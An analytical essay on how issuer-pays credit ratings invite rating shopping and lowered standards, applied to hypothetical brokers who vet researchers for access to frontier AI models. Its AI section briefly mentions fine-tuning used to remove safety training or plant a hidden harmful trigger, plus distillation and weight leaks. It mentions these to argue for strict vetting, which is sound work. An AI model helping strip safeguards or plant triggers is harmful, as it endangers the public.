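# Rating shopping and lowered standards when certifiers compete for clients, with the case of brokers of frontier AI model access

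## What certifiers do and what an access broker would do

Certifiers, such as credit rating agencies, auditors and vehicle inspectors, make judgements that other people rely on because they cannot easily check the matter themselves. In many of these trades, the party being judged chooses and pays the certifier. It can therefore collect several opinions and use only the most favourable, a practice known in the bond market as rating shopping. A certifier may also lower its standard to win the business, which economists call catering.

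The same problem could arise over access to the most capable AI models. Suppose a biologist wants to measure how much such a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and needs a version that does not refuse her questions. She applies to an access broker, an intermediary that vets researchers and arranges their access on behalf of the companies that develop the models. The broker turns her down because her project plan is vague and her laboratory would keep the model's answers on an ordinary shared drive. She sends the same application to another broker, which earns a fee for every researcher it places and does not know about the refusal. The second broker has a financial incentive to accept her, and if it does, the first may come under pressure to lower its own standard.

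### Why certifiers exist and who pays them

A company that sells a bond is borrowing from the buyer, and it knows far better than the buyer whether it will repay. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) explains that a lender who can't tell borrowers apart will attract too many bad ones. A big bank can investigate borrowers itself, but small institutions and private investors usually lack the scale to do so, and they turn to a specialist. Sound borrowers also benefit from the specialist because lenders can then distinguish them from shaky ones, and only the weakest borrowers would prefer not to be examined.

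Both sides of the market benefit, so either could pay. John Moody, who published the first public bond ratings in 1909, charged investors for a printed manual that graded American railroad bonds. No law required anyone to buy or follow it. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) used the introduction of these ratings to isolate their value as information alone. They found that Moody's grades moved bond yields and narrowed the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew. The firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch entered over the next fifteen years and also charged investors.

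Around 1970 the industry reversed this arrangement. Under the issuer-pays model, which still prevails, the company or bank that sells the bond pays for its rating, and the agency publishes the result for free. White notes that nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons for the change, but he offers two likely ones. High-speed photocopiers were spreading, and agencies that depended on selling manuals had reason to fear that subscribers would copy them for others. Regulators had also come to rely on ratings, so issuers needed them to sell bonds to banks and insurers and were willing to pay.

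People saw the conflict of interest at once, since an issuer could threaten to take its business to another agency unless it got the grade it wanted. When S&P announced fees for municipal issuers in 1968, a *New York Times* reporter asked one of its vice presidents whether they might create a conflict, and he said they would not. White adds that an agency could also pressure an issuer to become a client by threatening to publish an unflattering rating that nobody had ordered.

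Moody's began charging corporate issuers for ratings in 1970 and S&P only in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies graded the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their grades for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's until issuers paid both agencies, when they rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. The rise came only in bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The paper estimates the benefit to the issuer at roughly 0.1 percentage points of yield, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

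*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same episode differently. It reports that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, they became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that investors paid, and it treats the higher grades as a sign of better information. Rosa Abrantes-Metz, an economist, likewise said in a 2012 webinar on the industry that Moody's average rating had fallen and its accuracy had improved since 1970. Better information and catering may well both have been present, since better information does not obviously explain why S&P's grades rose only where the fee or the stakes were large, nor does catering obviously explain the better prediction of default. The episode establishes only that a certifier's judgements can shift when the payer changes.

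A public body could pay instead. In the same webinar, Abrantes-Metz described a proposal under which a regulator would assign the first rating agency on certain deals, perhaps at random, and might pay the fee on the public's behalf (slides of White 2012, *The Credit Rating Agencies*). Shopping depends on who chooses the certifier, which is a separate matter from who pays.

### The rating scale and its legal weight

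S&P's scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to C, with D for a borrower that has already defaulted. Pluses and minuses divide the grades from AA to CCC, and each step, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. S&P Global Ratings (2025) reserves AAA for borrowers whose capacity to meet their commitments is "extremely strong". Moody's writes its grades differently (Aaa, Baa3). Its grades and Fitch's also account for how much a lender would lose after a default, while S&P's reflect only the probability of default.

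S&P's rating scale ranks companies well by default risk. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had an S&P rating at the start of that year, 97 were already in the bottom CCC and C grades, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). But the same grade has carried different risks in different markets. S&P Global gives a five-year default rate of 0.34% for AAA-rated companies and 3.49%, about ten times as high, for AAA-rated structured finance (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages).

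The most important line on the scale falls between BBB-minus and BB-plus. Bonds above it are "investment grade" and bonds below it are "speculative", or junk. American bank regulators began using this line in their rules in the 1930s. They first let banks carry investment-grade bonds in their accounts at the original purchase price, but required them to carry speculative bonds at market value, which usually meant booking a loss. In 1936 they barred banks from buying speculative bonds at all, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". State insurance regulators later built ratings into their own rules, and federal pension regulators followed in the 1970s. White describes this as regulators handing safety judgements to private firms and giving those judgements the force of law. Even investors who did their own analysis now needed to know a bond's rating, because it determined whether banks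 could buy it.

The agencies themselves disclaimed any such role. S&P warned in its standard disclaimer that users "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision. White compares this disclaimer with a federal rule that barred certain savings associations from investing in bonds rated below investment grade.

If ratings carry legal consequences, somebody has to decide whose ratings count. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, wanted securities firms to hold more capital against riskier bonds and needed a list of acceptable rating agencies. It created a category called the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) and immediately included Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators adopted the list. Recognition makes an agency's grades usable for regulatory purposes, but the SEC does not thereby endorse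 any particular grade.

For decades the SEC published no criteria for recognising rating agencies. It recognised only four more in the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. In 2006 Congress required a formal, open process and gave the SEC some oversight powers, but forbade it to influence ratings or the agencies' business models. By mid-2013 there were ten recognised agencies. The law now requires the SEC to examine them every year and publish its essential findings, which appear among the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*.

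Regulatory recognition can make a rating valuable apart from any information it contains. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) describes a test of this by Kisgen and Strahan, using the Canadian agency DBRS. DBRS had already rated many companies when the SEC recognised it in 2003. After recognition, borrowing costs fell for companies that DBRS had rated higher than Moody's and S&P had, especially those near the investment-grade line. Costs did not change for companies that DBRS had rated the same or lower. The fall came from the regulatory benefits that a high DBRS grade now carried, since its low grades should also have mattered more if investors had simply come to think better of the agency.

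### Levels of access to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and outsiders can usually reach it only on its developer's terms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access into three tiers: black-box (the researcher sees only outputs), grey-box (the researcher sees some of the workings or has some ability to adjust them) and white-box (the researcher has full access). For brokerage, it is useful to distinguish four levels.

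At the lowest level of access, the researcher can only send queries and read the answers, which is enough to find many faults. Even this access carries a risk, because someone who sends enough well-chosen queries can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

A developer can also supply a version with reduced safeguards that answers questions the public version refuses. The biologist in the example needs this because she learns little from a refusal about what the model could do for a less scrupulous user. A developer can reduce safeguards at any of the three tiers, even if the researcher sees only outputs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators such versions "where appropriate".

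With fine-tuning, the researcher trains the model further on data she chooses. This can draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but an attacker could also use it to remove the safety training or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

Viewing a model's internals means seeing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. This allows the most thorough testing, but anyone who manages to copy the weights has the model permanently.

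Hurel and colleagues judge the power to alter a model's internals to be the most dangerous kind of access and queries to be among the least dangerous, though they find some risk in every kind. They call their severity ratings indicative and base them on published research, reported incidents and workshops with outside experts, in a project that Google supported. No standard package of access would suit most applicants. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers and a survey of past work, concludes that lack of access often limits research but that the access required varies greatly between fields. Whoever decides on applications therefore has to judge each case, and standards are easier to relax when they depend on judgement than on a checklist.

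### What an access broker would decide

An access broker would apply two standards, and either could be lowered without the other. In vetting, the broker would check who the applicant is, what her project is for, and whether it justifies the level of access she wants. Security requirements are the controls that she and the broker must maintain after she is admitted so that the model, the passwords to it and its dangerous outputs do not leak. Hurel and colleagues list measures of both kinds, including personnel screening, hardware security keys, session logs, credentials that expire automatically, and computing environments from which nobody can export data. They assign every measure either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly, and a broker would take over part of that work.

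An early leak shows why vetting researchers and controlling their access need separate treatment. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to external researchers it had approved, but did not restrict access to the underlying files. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the public file-sharing network BitTorrent. The approval step could not make up for the missing controls. Conversely, an impostor with a plausible project could pass a careless identity check and learn what he came to learn, even inside a perfectly sealed environment.

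The broker would have two kinds of client. Developers would delegate their access decisions to it and might pay it to save themselves the work. Researchers would apply to it for access and might pay as well. A researcher wants quick approval, the deepest access she can get and few burdensome controls. A developer may also like a broker that is cheap and fast and keeps outside researchers content, but it could lose its most valuable property if the broker admits a thief. That risk gives the developer a reason to want strict vetting, whereas a bond issuer has no comparable reason to want its own bond judged harshly.

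If a broker admitted the wrong applicant, much of the harm would fall on outsiders who are neither kind of client, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help, or members of the public exposed to a pathogen. Like bond investors, they would be harmed by someone else's lenient judgement, but they would be less able to protect themselves. An investor can read the rating, doubt it, or pay for another opinion, while these outsiders would not know that anyone had applied.

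A broker's approval would also be more like a recognised rating at the investment-grade line than like Moody's manual of 1909. The biologist needs the approval to get access, whether or not it is informative, and approval from the laxest broker on a developer's list would give her the same access as approval from the strictest. No common rulebook prevents brokers from differing in strictness. When Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models, and they described access decisions as "ad hoc".

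Competing access brokers are still mostly a proposal. Developers largely run their own access programmes, such as OpenAI's, which gives vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive models, and there is no record of rival brokers competing for the same applicants. Evidence on how competition would affect brokers' standards must therefore come from other certifiers. Bond ratings provide the most evidence because each is a dated judgement on a public scale that can later be checked against whether the bond defaulted.

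## How shopping and competition lower standards

A bond can carry too high a rating even if every agency that examined it was honest and careful. Agencies estimate default risk from incomplete information, so some estimates are too high and others too low, and an issuer that collects several ratings can publish only the highest. In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp showed that this selection could inflate published ratings even when each agency's own forecasts were right on average. Catering is a separate mechanism in which the certifier departs from its own analysis.

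### The best of several honest opinions

Suppose each agency's estimate equals the bond's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve centred on zero. If an issuer asks one agency and publishes its estimate, the published estimate is accurate on average. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher estimate, it is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread). The average excess rises to 0.85 with three agencies and 1.16 with five.

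The effect on the grade depends on the size of those errors. Agencies that rate an ordinary manufacturer read the same accounts and know how similar companies have fared. If their errors have a standard deviation of a fifth of a notch, the best of three opinions is too high by about a sixth of a notch, which would rarely change the grade. Securities built from thousands of mortgages are much harder to judge. Jeon and Lovo (2013) explain in *Credit Rating Industry* that the estimated risk of these securities is very sensitive to assumptions about how likely the loans are to default together. If the standard deviation rises to one and a half notches, the best of three opinions is about 1.3 notches too high. Wide disagreement also gives the issuer more reason to seek another opinion, so complexity can increase both the number of opinions and the gain from choosing among them.

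Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings inflation appeared only shortly before the 2008 crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. The two argued that issuers gained little from shopping until they began selling assets complex enough for honest agencies to disagree about.

Issuers can easily select among ratings because an agency tells them the likely grade before they decide whether to pay a further fee for publication. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who acknowledged in 2008 that there was "a lot of rating shopping" and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

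If investors knew that an issuer had obtained other opinions and left them unpublished, they could discount the published rating. Otherwise they can only discount all ratings, which penalises issuers that asked a single agency. Some investors also have little reason to discount ratings. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can use an inflated rating at face value to show that it has followed the rules. Even a correct discount can't replace the information about a particular bond in the unpublished opinions.

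Shopping has limits, though. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Is There Misdiagnosis and Mistreatment in the Market for Credit Ratings?*, notes that issuers often buy a AAA from S&P together with a lower grade from Moody's, which they would never do if they were only shopping for the best rating. Some investors need two ratings. In the early 1980s, for instance, the SEC limited money market funds to securities that at least two recognised agencies had rated highly. A two-rating rule works best when there are few agencies. If an issuer shows the two highest of three ratings, the lower of the two is the middle opinion, which is right on average. If it can choose from five, the lower one is too favourable by about half a standard deviation.

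### Repeated applications to honest brokers

An access broker would give a yes or a no instead of a grade, but applicants could still shop among brokers for the answer they want. Suppose, for illustration, that each broker wrongly admits 5% of unfit applicants (nobody has measured the real rate), that the brokers' mistakes are independent, and that a refused applicant goes to the next broker. The chance that at least one of three brokers admits an unfit applicant is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With five brokers it is 23%. The chance rises even though no broker has lowered its standards, and each could truthfully report that it still refuses 95% of the unfit applicants it sees.

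Later brokers also see a worse set of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a first broker, 50 of them unfit, and every broker admits 90% of fit applicants and 5% of unfit ones. The first broker refuses 95 fit people and about 48 unfit ones. If they all try a second broker, a third of its applicants are unfit, compared with 5% at the first. If everyone the second broker refuses tries a third, more than 80% of the third broker's applicants are unfit. A broker that doesn't know other brokers have refused its applicants would treat them as an ordinary group. Jeon and Lovo point out that rating shopping resembles an older model in which competing banks each test a borrower's creditworthiness.

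These figures change if the brokers tend to make the same mistakes. If all of them ran identical checks on identical documents, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all, and his chance of admission would stay at 5% however many he tried. More plausibly, a good forgery would fool every broker, while other mistakes would depend on who reviewed the file. If half of the unfit applicants a broker admits could have fooled every broker, 10% of unfit applicants would get in after trying three brokers and 14% after trying five. With uniform checks, however, no broker would catch what another had missed.

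Brokers could also share a record of refusals. If every broker honoured the first refusal, the share of unfit applicants admitted would again stay at 5%, but a tenth of fit applicants would be permanently shut out. With three independent tries, only one in a thousand fit applicants would be left without access. Under a milder rule, each broker would read why earlier brokers had refused an applicant and then decide for itself. If reading those reasons cut the later brokers' error rate to 1%, 7% of unfit applicants would gain access within three tries and 9% within five.

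| Brokers tried | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes common to all brokers | Later brokers read earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 9% |

So far the order in which an applicant tries the brokers has not mattered, because all of them are equally strict. Where certifiers differ, a client may start with the strictest and work downwards. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers do this when buyers cannot tell that they failed the harder test, because passing it is worth more and a hidden failure does them little harm. A researcher would have no such reason to start with the strictest broker if every broker's approval gave access to the same model. An impostor would go first to the broker he thought most lenient.

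### When a lower standard pays

A strict certifier that loses clients to shopping may begin to doubt its own standard. Abrantes-Metz gives an example from structured finance, where an agency awards AAA only if other investors will absorb a certain share of the losses first. Suppose S&P requires a cushion of 10% and Moody's sincerely believes that 9.9% is enough. Issuers buy only the Moody's rating. Bonds this safe nearly always perform well, so the ones with the smaller cushion do well for years, and S&P's analysts can't point to any losses that prove them right. They revisit an uncertain number in their model and conclude that 9.9% is defensible. Then some agency settles on 9.8%. The standard can keep falling this way until a crisis reveals that it is too low, even if everyone acts in good faith. Abrantes-Metz thinks this is more likely where there are more agencies.

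Bolton and colleagues model an agency that deliberately inflates ratings. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest are bad and sometimes default. The agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good, and proposes a rating to the issuer. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

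The agency's future business is what keeps it honest. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors learn what the agency's signal had been. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the signal was bad they ignore the agency's ratings from then on. An agency with a bad signal therefore inflates the rating if

F > q × V,

where F is today's fee, q is the chance of exposure, and V is the future profit it would lose. The chance of exposure is the probability that the bad signal is right multiplied by the probability that a bad investment defaults. If signals are right 80% of the time and one bad investment in eight defaults, q is 10%. Bolton and colleagues admit that investors can rarely tell a lie from a mistake so cleanly, and any doubt on that point makes exposure less likely.

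If inflating a rating earns a certifier a fee of 1 but carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would end its future profits, the certifier stays honest only if it expects those profits to exceed 10. A sole certifier that expects 20 would lose 2 on average by inflating, so it reports honestly. If four certifiers share the same clients at the same fee, each expects 5 and would lose only 0.5 on average, so each inflates.

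The example assumes that competition leaves the fee unchanged. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, competition lowers the fee because investors learn less from a second good rating than from the first. In a two-period version where future profits depend on those lower fees, both sides of the inequality shrink in proportion, so competing agencies inflate ratings under exactly the same condition as a sole agency. If the fee in the example fell to 0.25, each of the four certifiers would risk 0.5 to gain 0.25 and would stay honest.

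But an issuer in that model can buy ratings from both agencies, so one agency can make a sale without taking a client from the other. A researcher needs only one broker's approval, so competing brokers would have to divide the applicants among them, and each could expect less future business even if the fee per applicant stayed the same. Jeon and Lovo cite work by Strausz which suggests that lower fees can make a certifier easier to bribe.

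An agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors will believe it. Bolton and colleagues distinguish sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives and see through inflation, from trusting investors, who take every rating at face value. Only trusting investors pay the high price for a bond with an inflated rating, so the agency's fee rises with their share of the market. Trusting investors need not be foolish. A pension fund manager has little reason to investigate a rating if their pay barely depends on returns, or if the rules they follow simply require a good rating.

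In a boom, more investors are trusting and fewer investments default, so inflating ratings earns more and investors catch it less often. If the chance of exposure in the example falls from 10% to 4%, even the sole certifier would face an expected loss of only 0.8 against a gain of 1, so it would inflate too. An agency also has less to lose from exposure near the end of a boom than at the start, because less of the boom's profit is still ahead of it.

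A large deal creates a similar temptation. Jeon and Lovo put the usual fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond at 0.04 to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. If the normal fee is 1, a deal three times the usual size would pay 3. The sole certifier would inflate that rating because the fee exceeds the 2 it has at stake.

A certifier can also profit by exploiting a strong reputation. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) study a single agency that can charge more as investors become surer of its honesty. An agency that cares only about profit first rates accurately to win their confidence. Once they are confident enough, it earns more by selling inflated ratings at the higher fee, provided ratings are a major source of its income. The incentive to inflate ratings grows with the share of its business that comes from complex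 products.

That agency has no rivals, so catering doesn't require competition. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a trading platform that publishes sellers' reputations and earns a commission on each sale. In the model, the platform has an incentive to inflate those reputations because doing so brings in more commission. A broker that earned a fee for each researcher it placed would face the same incentive even if it were the only broker.

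Competition can do harm even when every agency is truthful. If signals are right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good report from one agency, but a 36% chance of at least one good report from two. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that one truthful agency serves the market better than two, as long as enough investors are trusting. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates, and a market with no agency does better than one whose agencies call everything good. Shopping and catering work differently, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. If issuers had to pay before seeing their ratings, agencies would have no reason to inflate them, but issuers could still hide the bad ones.

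### When rivalry raises standards

Rating agencies have long argued that inflating ratings would endanger the reputation their business depends on. Mariano describes the standard view that reputation would keep ratings reliable if agencies had no conflicts of interest. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, model a market where issuers pay and find that reputation still ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments. Some distortion remains because an issuer need not reveal a rating it has bought.

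In theory, competition can also make certifiers more informative. *Financial Reporting and Credit Ratings* (Lee and Schantl, 2018) traces this argument to a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, in which a firm hires a certifier before knowing the result. A sole certifier reveals very little and still captures the whole value of its service. Firms pay for an uninformative certificate because buyers would assume the worst of a firm without one. If certifiers compete, a good firm can move to one that will distinguish it from bad firms. Competing certifiers may then reveal everything they know for a minimal fee.

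In a 2007 model of banks that both advise investors and sell them products, Bolton and colleagues had themselves found that competition always reduced the incentive to oversell, because each bank needed to set itself apart from the others. Investors in that model choose their own bank, whereas a bond's issuer chooses the rating agency and investors see only the ratings the issuer bought.

Abrantes-Metz doubts that competition among rating agencies would necessarily help. She argues that it makes a given level of quality cheaper but may raise or lower the level itself. In Lee and Schantl's model, competition also lowers rating fees, so a firm keeps more of the gain from a good rating and has more reason to falsify its accounts before the agencies see them. Cheaper access could likewise give a researcher more reason to embellish an application.

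Several conditions decide whether rivalry raises or lowers standards:

- Users have to choose the certifier and be able to recognise good work. If the client chooses and wants only a favourable answer, certifiers will compete to give one.
- It helps if the client must commit before learning the result and cannot hide it afterwards. Lizzeri's clients commit in advance, whereas bond issuers can look at a rating before deciding whether to buy it.
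- Mistakes have to come to light, and soon. Jeon and Lovo describe a new agency that must prove its accuracy within a limited time. If it honestly gives a bad rating, the issuer abandons the project, and nobody ever learns whether the agency was right. A new broker would have the same difficulty in proving that a refusal had been correct.
- Clients should not know more than users do about how lenient the certifier is. In a model by Frenkel, which Jeon and Lovo summarise, issuers know the quality of their own projects and so notice when an agency is generous. The agency can become known among them as lax while investors still think it strict.
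- No single client should be too important to lose. Abrantes-Metz thinks this explains why the inflation before 2008 appeared in structured finance, where a few large banks supplied most of the business, and not in corporate bonds, although issuers paid in both markets.
- The certifier's approval should be worth little unless it is accurate. Jeon and Lovo report the prediction that agencies whose ratings carry legal force will compete by being lenient, since they are all selling much the same permission. They see some truth in this view, and note that the major agencies remained very powerful after the crisis had damaged their reputations.

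## Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of bonds backed by home loans and $736 billion of more complicated securities that banks built largely from such bonds, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured finance securities, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Banks chose and paid the agencies, so rating shopping and catering to clients are obvious possible causes. But the agencies had also misjudged the American housing market, as had many people who earned no rating fees.

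### How a bank turned mortgages into AAA bonds

A bank with $100 million of home loans to sell usually divided the pool into layers, called tranches, that took losses in a fixed order, rather than into equal shares. If the bottom layer was $5 million, the middle layer $15 million and the top layer $80 million, losses of $12 million would wipe out the bottom layer and take $7 million from the middle one. The owners of the top layer would still be paid in full, and would lose money only if losses exceeded $20 million.

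Banks then repeated the operation with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds or loans cut into layers in the same way. Many CDOs bought the lower-rated layers of mortgage securities and turned most of them into new AAA bonds. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) report in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that 70 to 85% of the securities in a typical structured deal were AAA.

The safe size of the AAA layer depends on how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 equal mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if more than 20 default (ignoring whatever the lender recovers by selling the houses). If defaults are independent, the top layer loses money in fewer than one in a thousand such pools. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump in which each mortgage has a 30% chance of default, and that the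 chance is otherwise 7.8%, which keeps the overall average at 10%. The top layer then loses money about one time in ten, even though each mortgage is as risky as before and the correlation between any two mortgages' defaults is only about 5%.

Many CDOs were badly exposed to such a slump. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 that held other structured securities. The average one owned about 150 securities, but about 70% of its pool was in mortgage and home equity securities and another 19% was in other CDOs, which were also mostly tied to housing. About three quarters of the pool dated from 2005 and 2006.

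The bank wanted the top layer to be large because investors accept a lower interest rate on AAA debt. If they accept one percentage point less, moving 10% of a $1 billion deal from a lower layer into the AAA layer saves $1 million a year. Regulation also increased demand, because an insurer or pension fund that could not buy risky loans directly could buy a AAA bond backed by a pool of them. These bonds usually paid more than AAA corporate bonds.

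### Hiring, persuading and dropping an agency

Bankers often knew roughly what rating they would get before they asked for one, because the agencies gave them free access to their rating software. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the usual next steps. The bank sent an outline of the deal to the business manager at one or more agencies. The business manager passed it to an analytical manager, and their two groups decided whether to take the job. The bank then supplied more detail, often before it had bought all the assets, so the analysts worked partly from a forecast of the pool's contents.

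The bank and the agency repeatedly discussed the assumptions behind a rating. If the rating was still too low, the bank could change the deal, such as by shrinking the AAA layer, or pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other directly, but bankers could selectively tell one agency about the other's preliminary view (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*).

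Two former managers at Moody's described this pressure to the Inquiry Commission. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated such CDOs, said he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal, and that the banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt said banks readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to gain leverage in disputes.

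Banks sought two ratings because buyers wanted them. The prospectus of one CDO, Independence III, required a AAA from S&P and the equivalent from Moody's as a condition of the sale. Griffin and colleagues estimate that a second top rating was worth about $1.5 million to the seller of an average deal, while the rating fee was about $500,000. Because there were three large agencies, a bank refused a top rating by one could often get its second from another.

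### The investigations and settlements

In 2011 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* after two years of examining e-mails, memos and other internal documents. The Subcommittee called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis" and found that the conflict of interest under issuer-pays was a significant reason for them. It also listed the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few staff to rate deals and monitor them afterwards as causes. In addition, it blamed the rules that required banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets.

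Agencies threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's report of the findings. In 2007 a Moody's analyst told a Merrill Lynch banker that he could not have a final rating until they had resolved the "fee issue", according to a *Financial Times* example that Tax Research UK reproduced in *Senate inquiry faults ratings agencies*. An earlier SEC examination found an analyst who thought her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

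The agencies answered that a few embarrassing messages proved little. The SEC had reviewed more than two million e-mails, and S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, submitted to the Senate, Raiter (2010) gave the SEC's lack of oversight as his first reason for the agencies' failure. He had led S&P's residential mortgage group until 2005.

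The Senate investigators also criticised the agencies for continuing to award top ratings for months after house prices had turned, then downgrading securities in bulk in July 2007. The report's staff called those sudden downgrades perhaps the most important "immediate trigger" of the crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Before the downgrades, according to the Inquiry Commission, inflated ratings may have increased demand for mortgage securities, and so the number of risky mortgages that lenders could sell.

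S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of these securities. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for almost $864 million. Neither company admitted breaking the law, and because both settled, no trial tested how far the pursuit of business had changed particular ratings. The documents establish that analysts worked under commercial pressure. Researchers could study statistically whether that pressure affected the ratings by comparing the results of the agencies' models with the final grades.

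### Ratings above the agency's own model

The published version of Griffin and Tang's paper on subjectivity (2012) covers 916 CDOs rated by one top agency. For each CDO, it compares the share that the agency's main model would allow as AAA with the share that actually received the rating. In the 2009 draft, the actual AAA share was larger in 84% of cases, and the average excess was 12.1% of the deal. The agency added 26.8 percentage points where the model allowed the smallest AAA share (42.6%), and almost nothing where it allowed the largest.

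An analyst may have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the bonds. Griffin and Tang tested such explanations and found that they did not account for the additions. The CDOs with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades. If the additions had reflected sound judgement about facts outside the model, those CDOs' ratings should have held up at least as well as the others.

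They also found that until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA securities met only the default standard that the agency had set for AA. This departure was worth less than the first, about 2.7% of the deal. The two departures together left the average AAA layer with only as much protection as the agency's own rules required for BBB. The draft puts the difference in value between AAA and BBB at about $94 million per CDO.

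A comparison within one agency makes it harder to accept that honest error fully explains an agency's additions. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions of the division that rated new deals with those of the department that monitored the same deals afterwards. Both used the same model, but the ratings division used more favourable assumptions. Changes in the pool between the two reports did not explain the gap, and the CDOs that had received the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. If the ratings division had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA layer that failed a key test.

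### Securities with one rating and with several

Comparing how securities with one rating and securities with two perform can help distinguish shopping from catering. If agencies keep to their standards and banks shop, a security probably has only one rating because another agency would not rate it as highly, so it should do worse than a security with two. If agencies loosen their standards to match each other, the second rating adds no assurance.

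Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for the first pattern in 30,499 securities held by their 534 CDOs. After adjusting for the type of security and year of issue, securities with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Among those that began as AAA, the gap was nearly 14 points. Securities rated only by S&P did worst overall, though not within the AAA group. Without the adjustments, securities with more ratings were downgraded more often, at 13% of those with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

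Even if the adjusted result is right, selective publication can't have caused most of the collapse, because only 6% of the securities had a single rating and more than 80% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz draw the same conclusion, and add that a bank's threat to drop one of two agencies could make both more lenient, even when both ended up rating the deal.

Griffin and colleagues then tested that possibility on 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, which included $1.8 trillion of AAA debt. Moody's and S&P had both rated about 85% of that debt by value. When both rated a security and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed 96% of the time. Buyers found this reassuring and accepted yields about 0.05 percentage points lower on deals with both ratings than on deals with only one.

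The comfort was misplaced, because deals with both ratings did worse than deals with only one, especially among those from 2006 and 2007. The odds that a deal with only one of the two ratings would default on its terms were roughly a third of the odds for a deal with both. Default was measured by a formal notice that a deal had broken a condition in its prospectus, which doesn't depend on any agency's opinion. The result conflicts with that of Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they studied the securities inside the pools, and their ratings data stopped in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves to June 2010. The weakness of their study is its small comparison group, since only about 11% of the deals had just one of the two ratings, and those may have differed in ways the controls missed.

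Their more telling test uses 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. When run through the same model, the two sets of assumptions gave AAA layers that differed in size by an average of 6% of the deal, yet the published ratings were nearly always the same.

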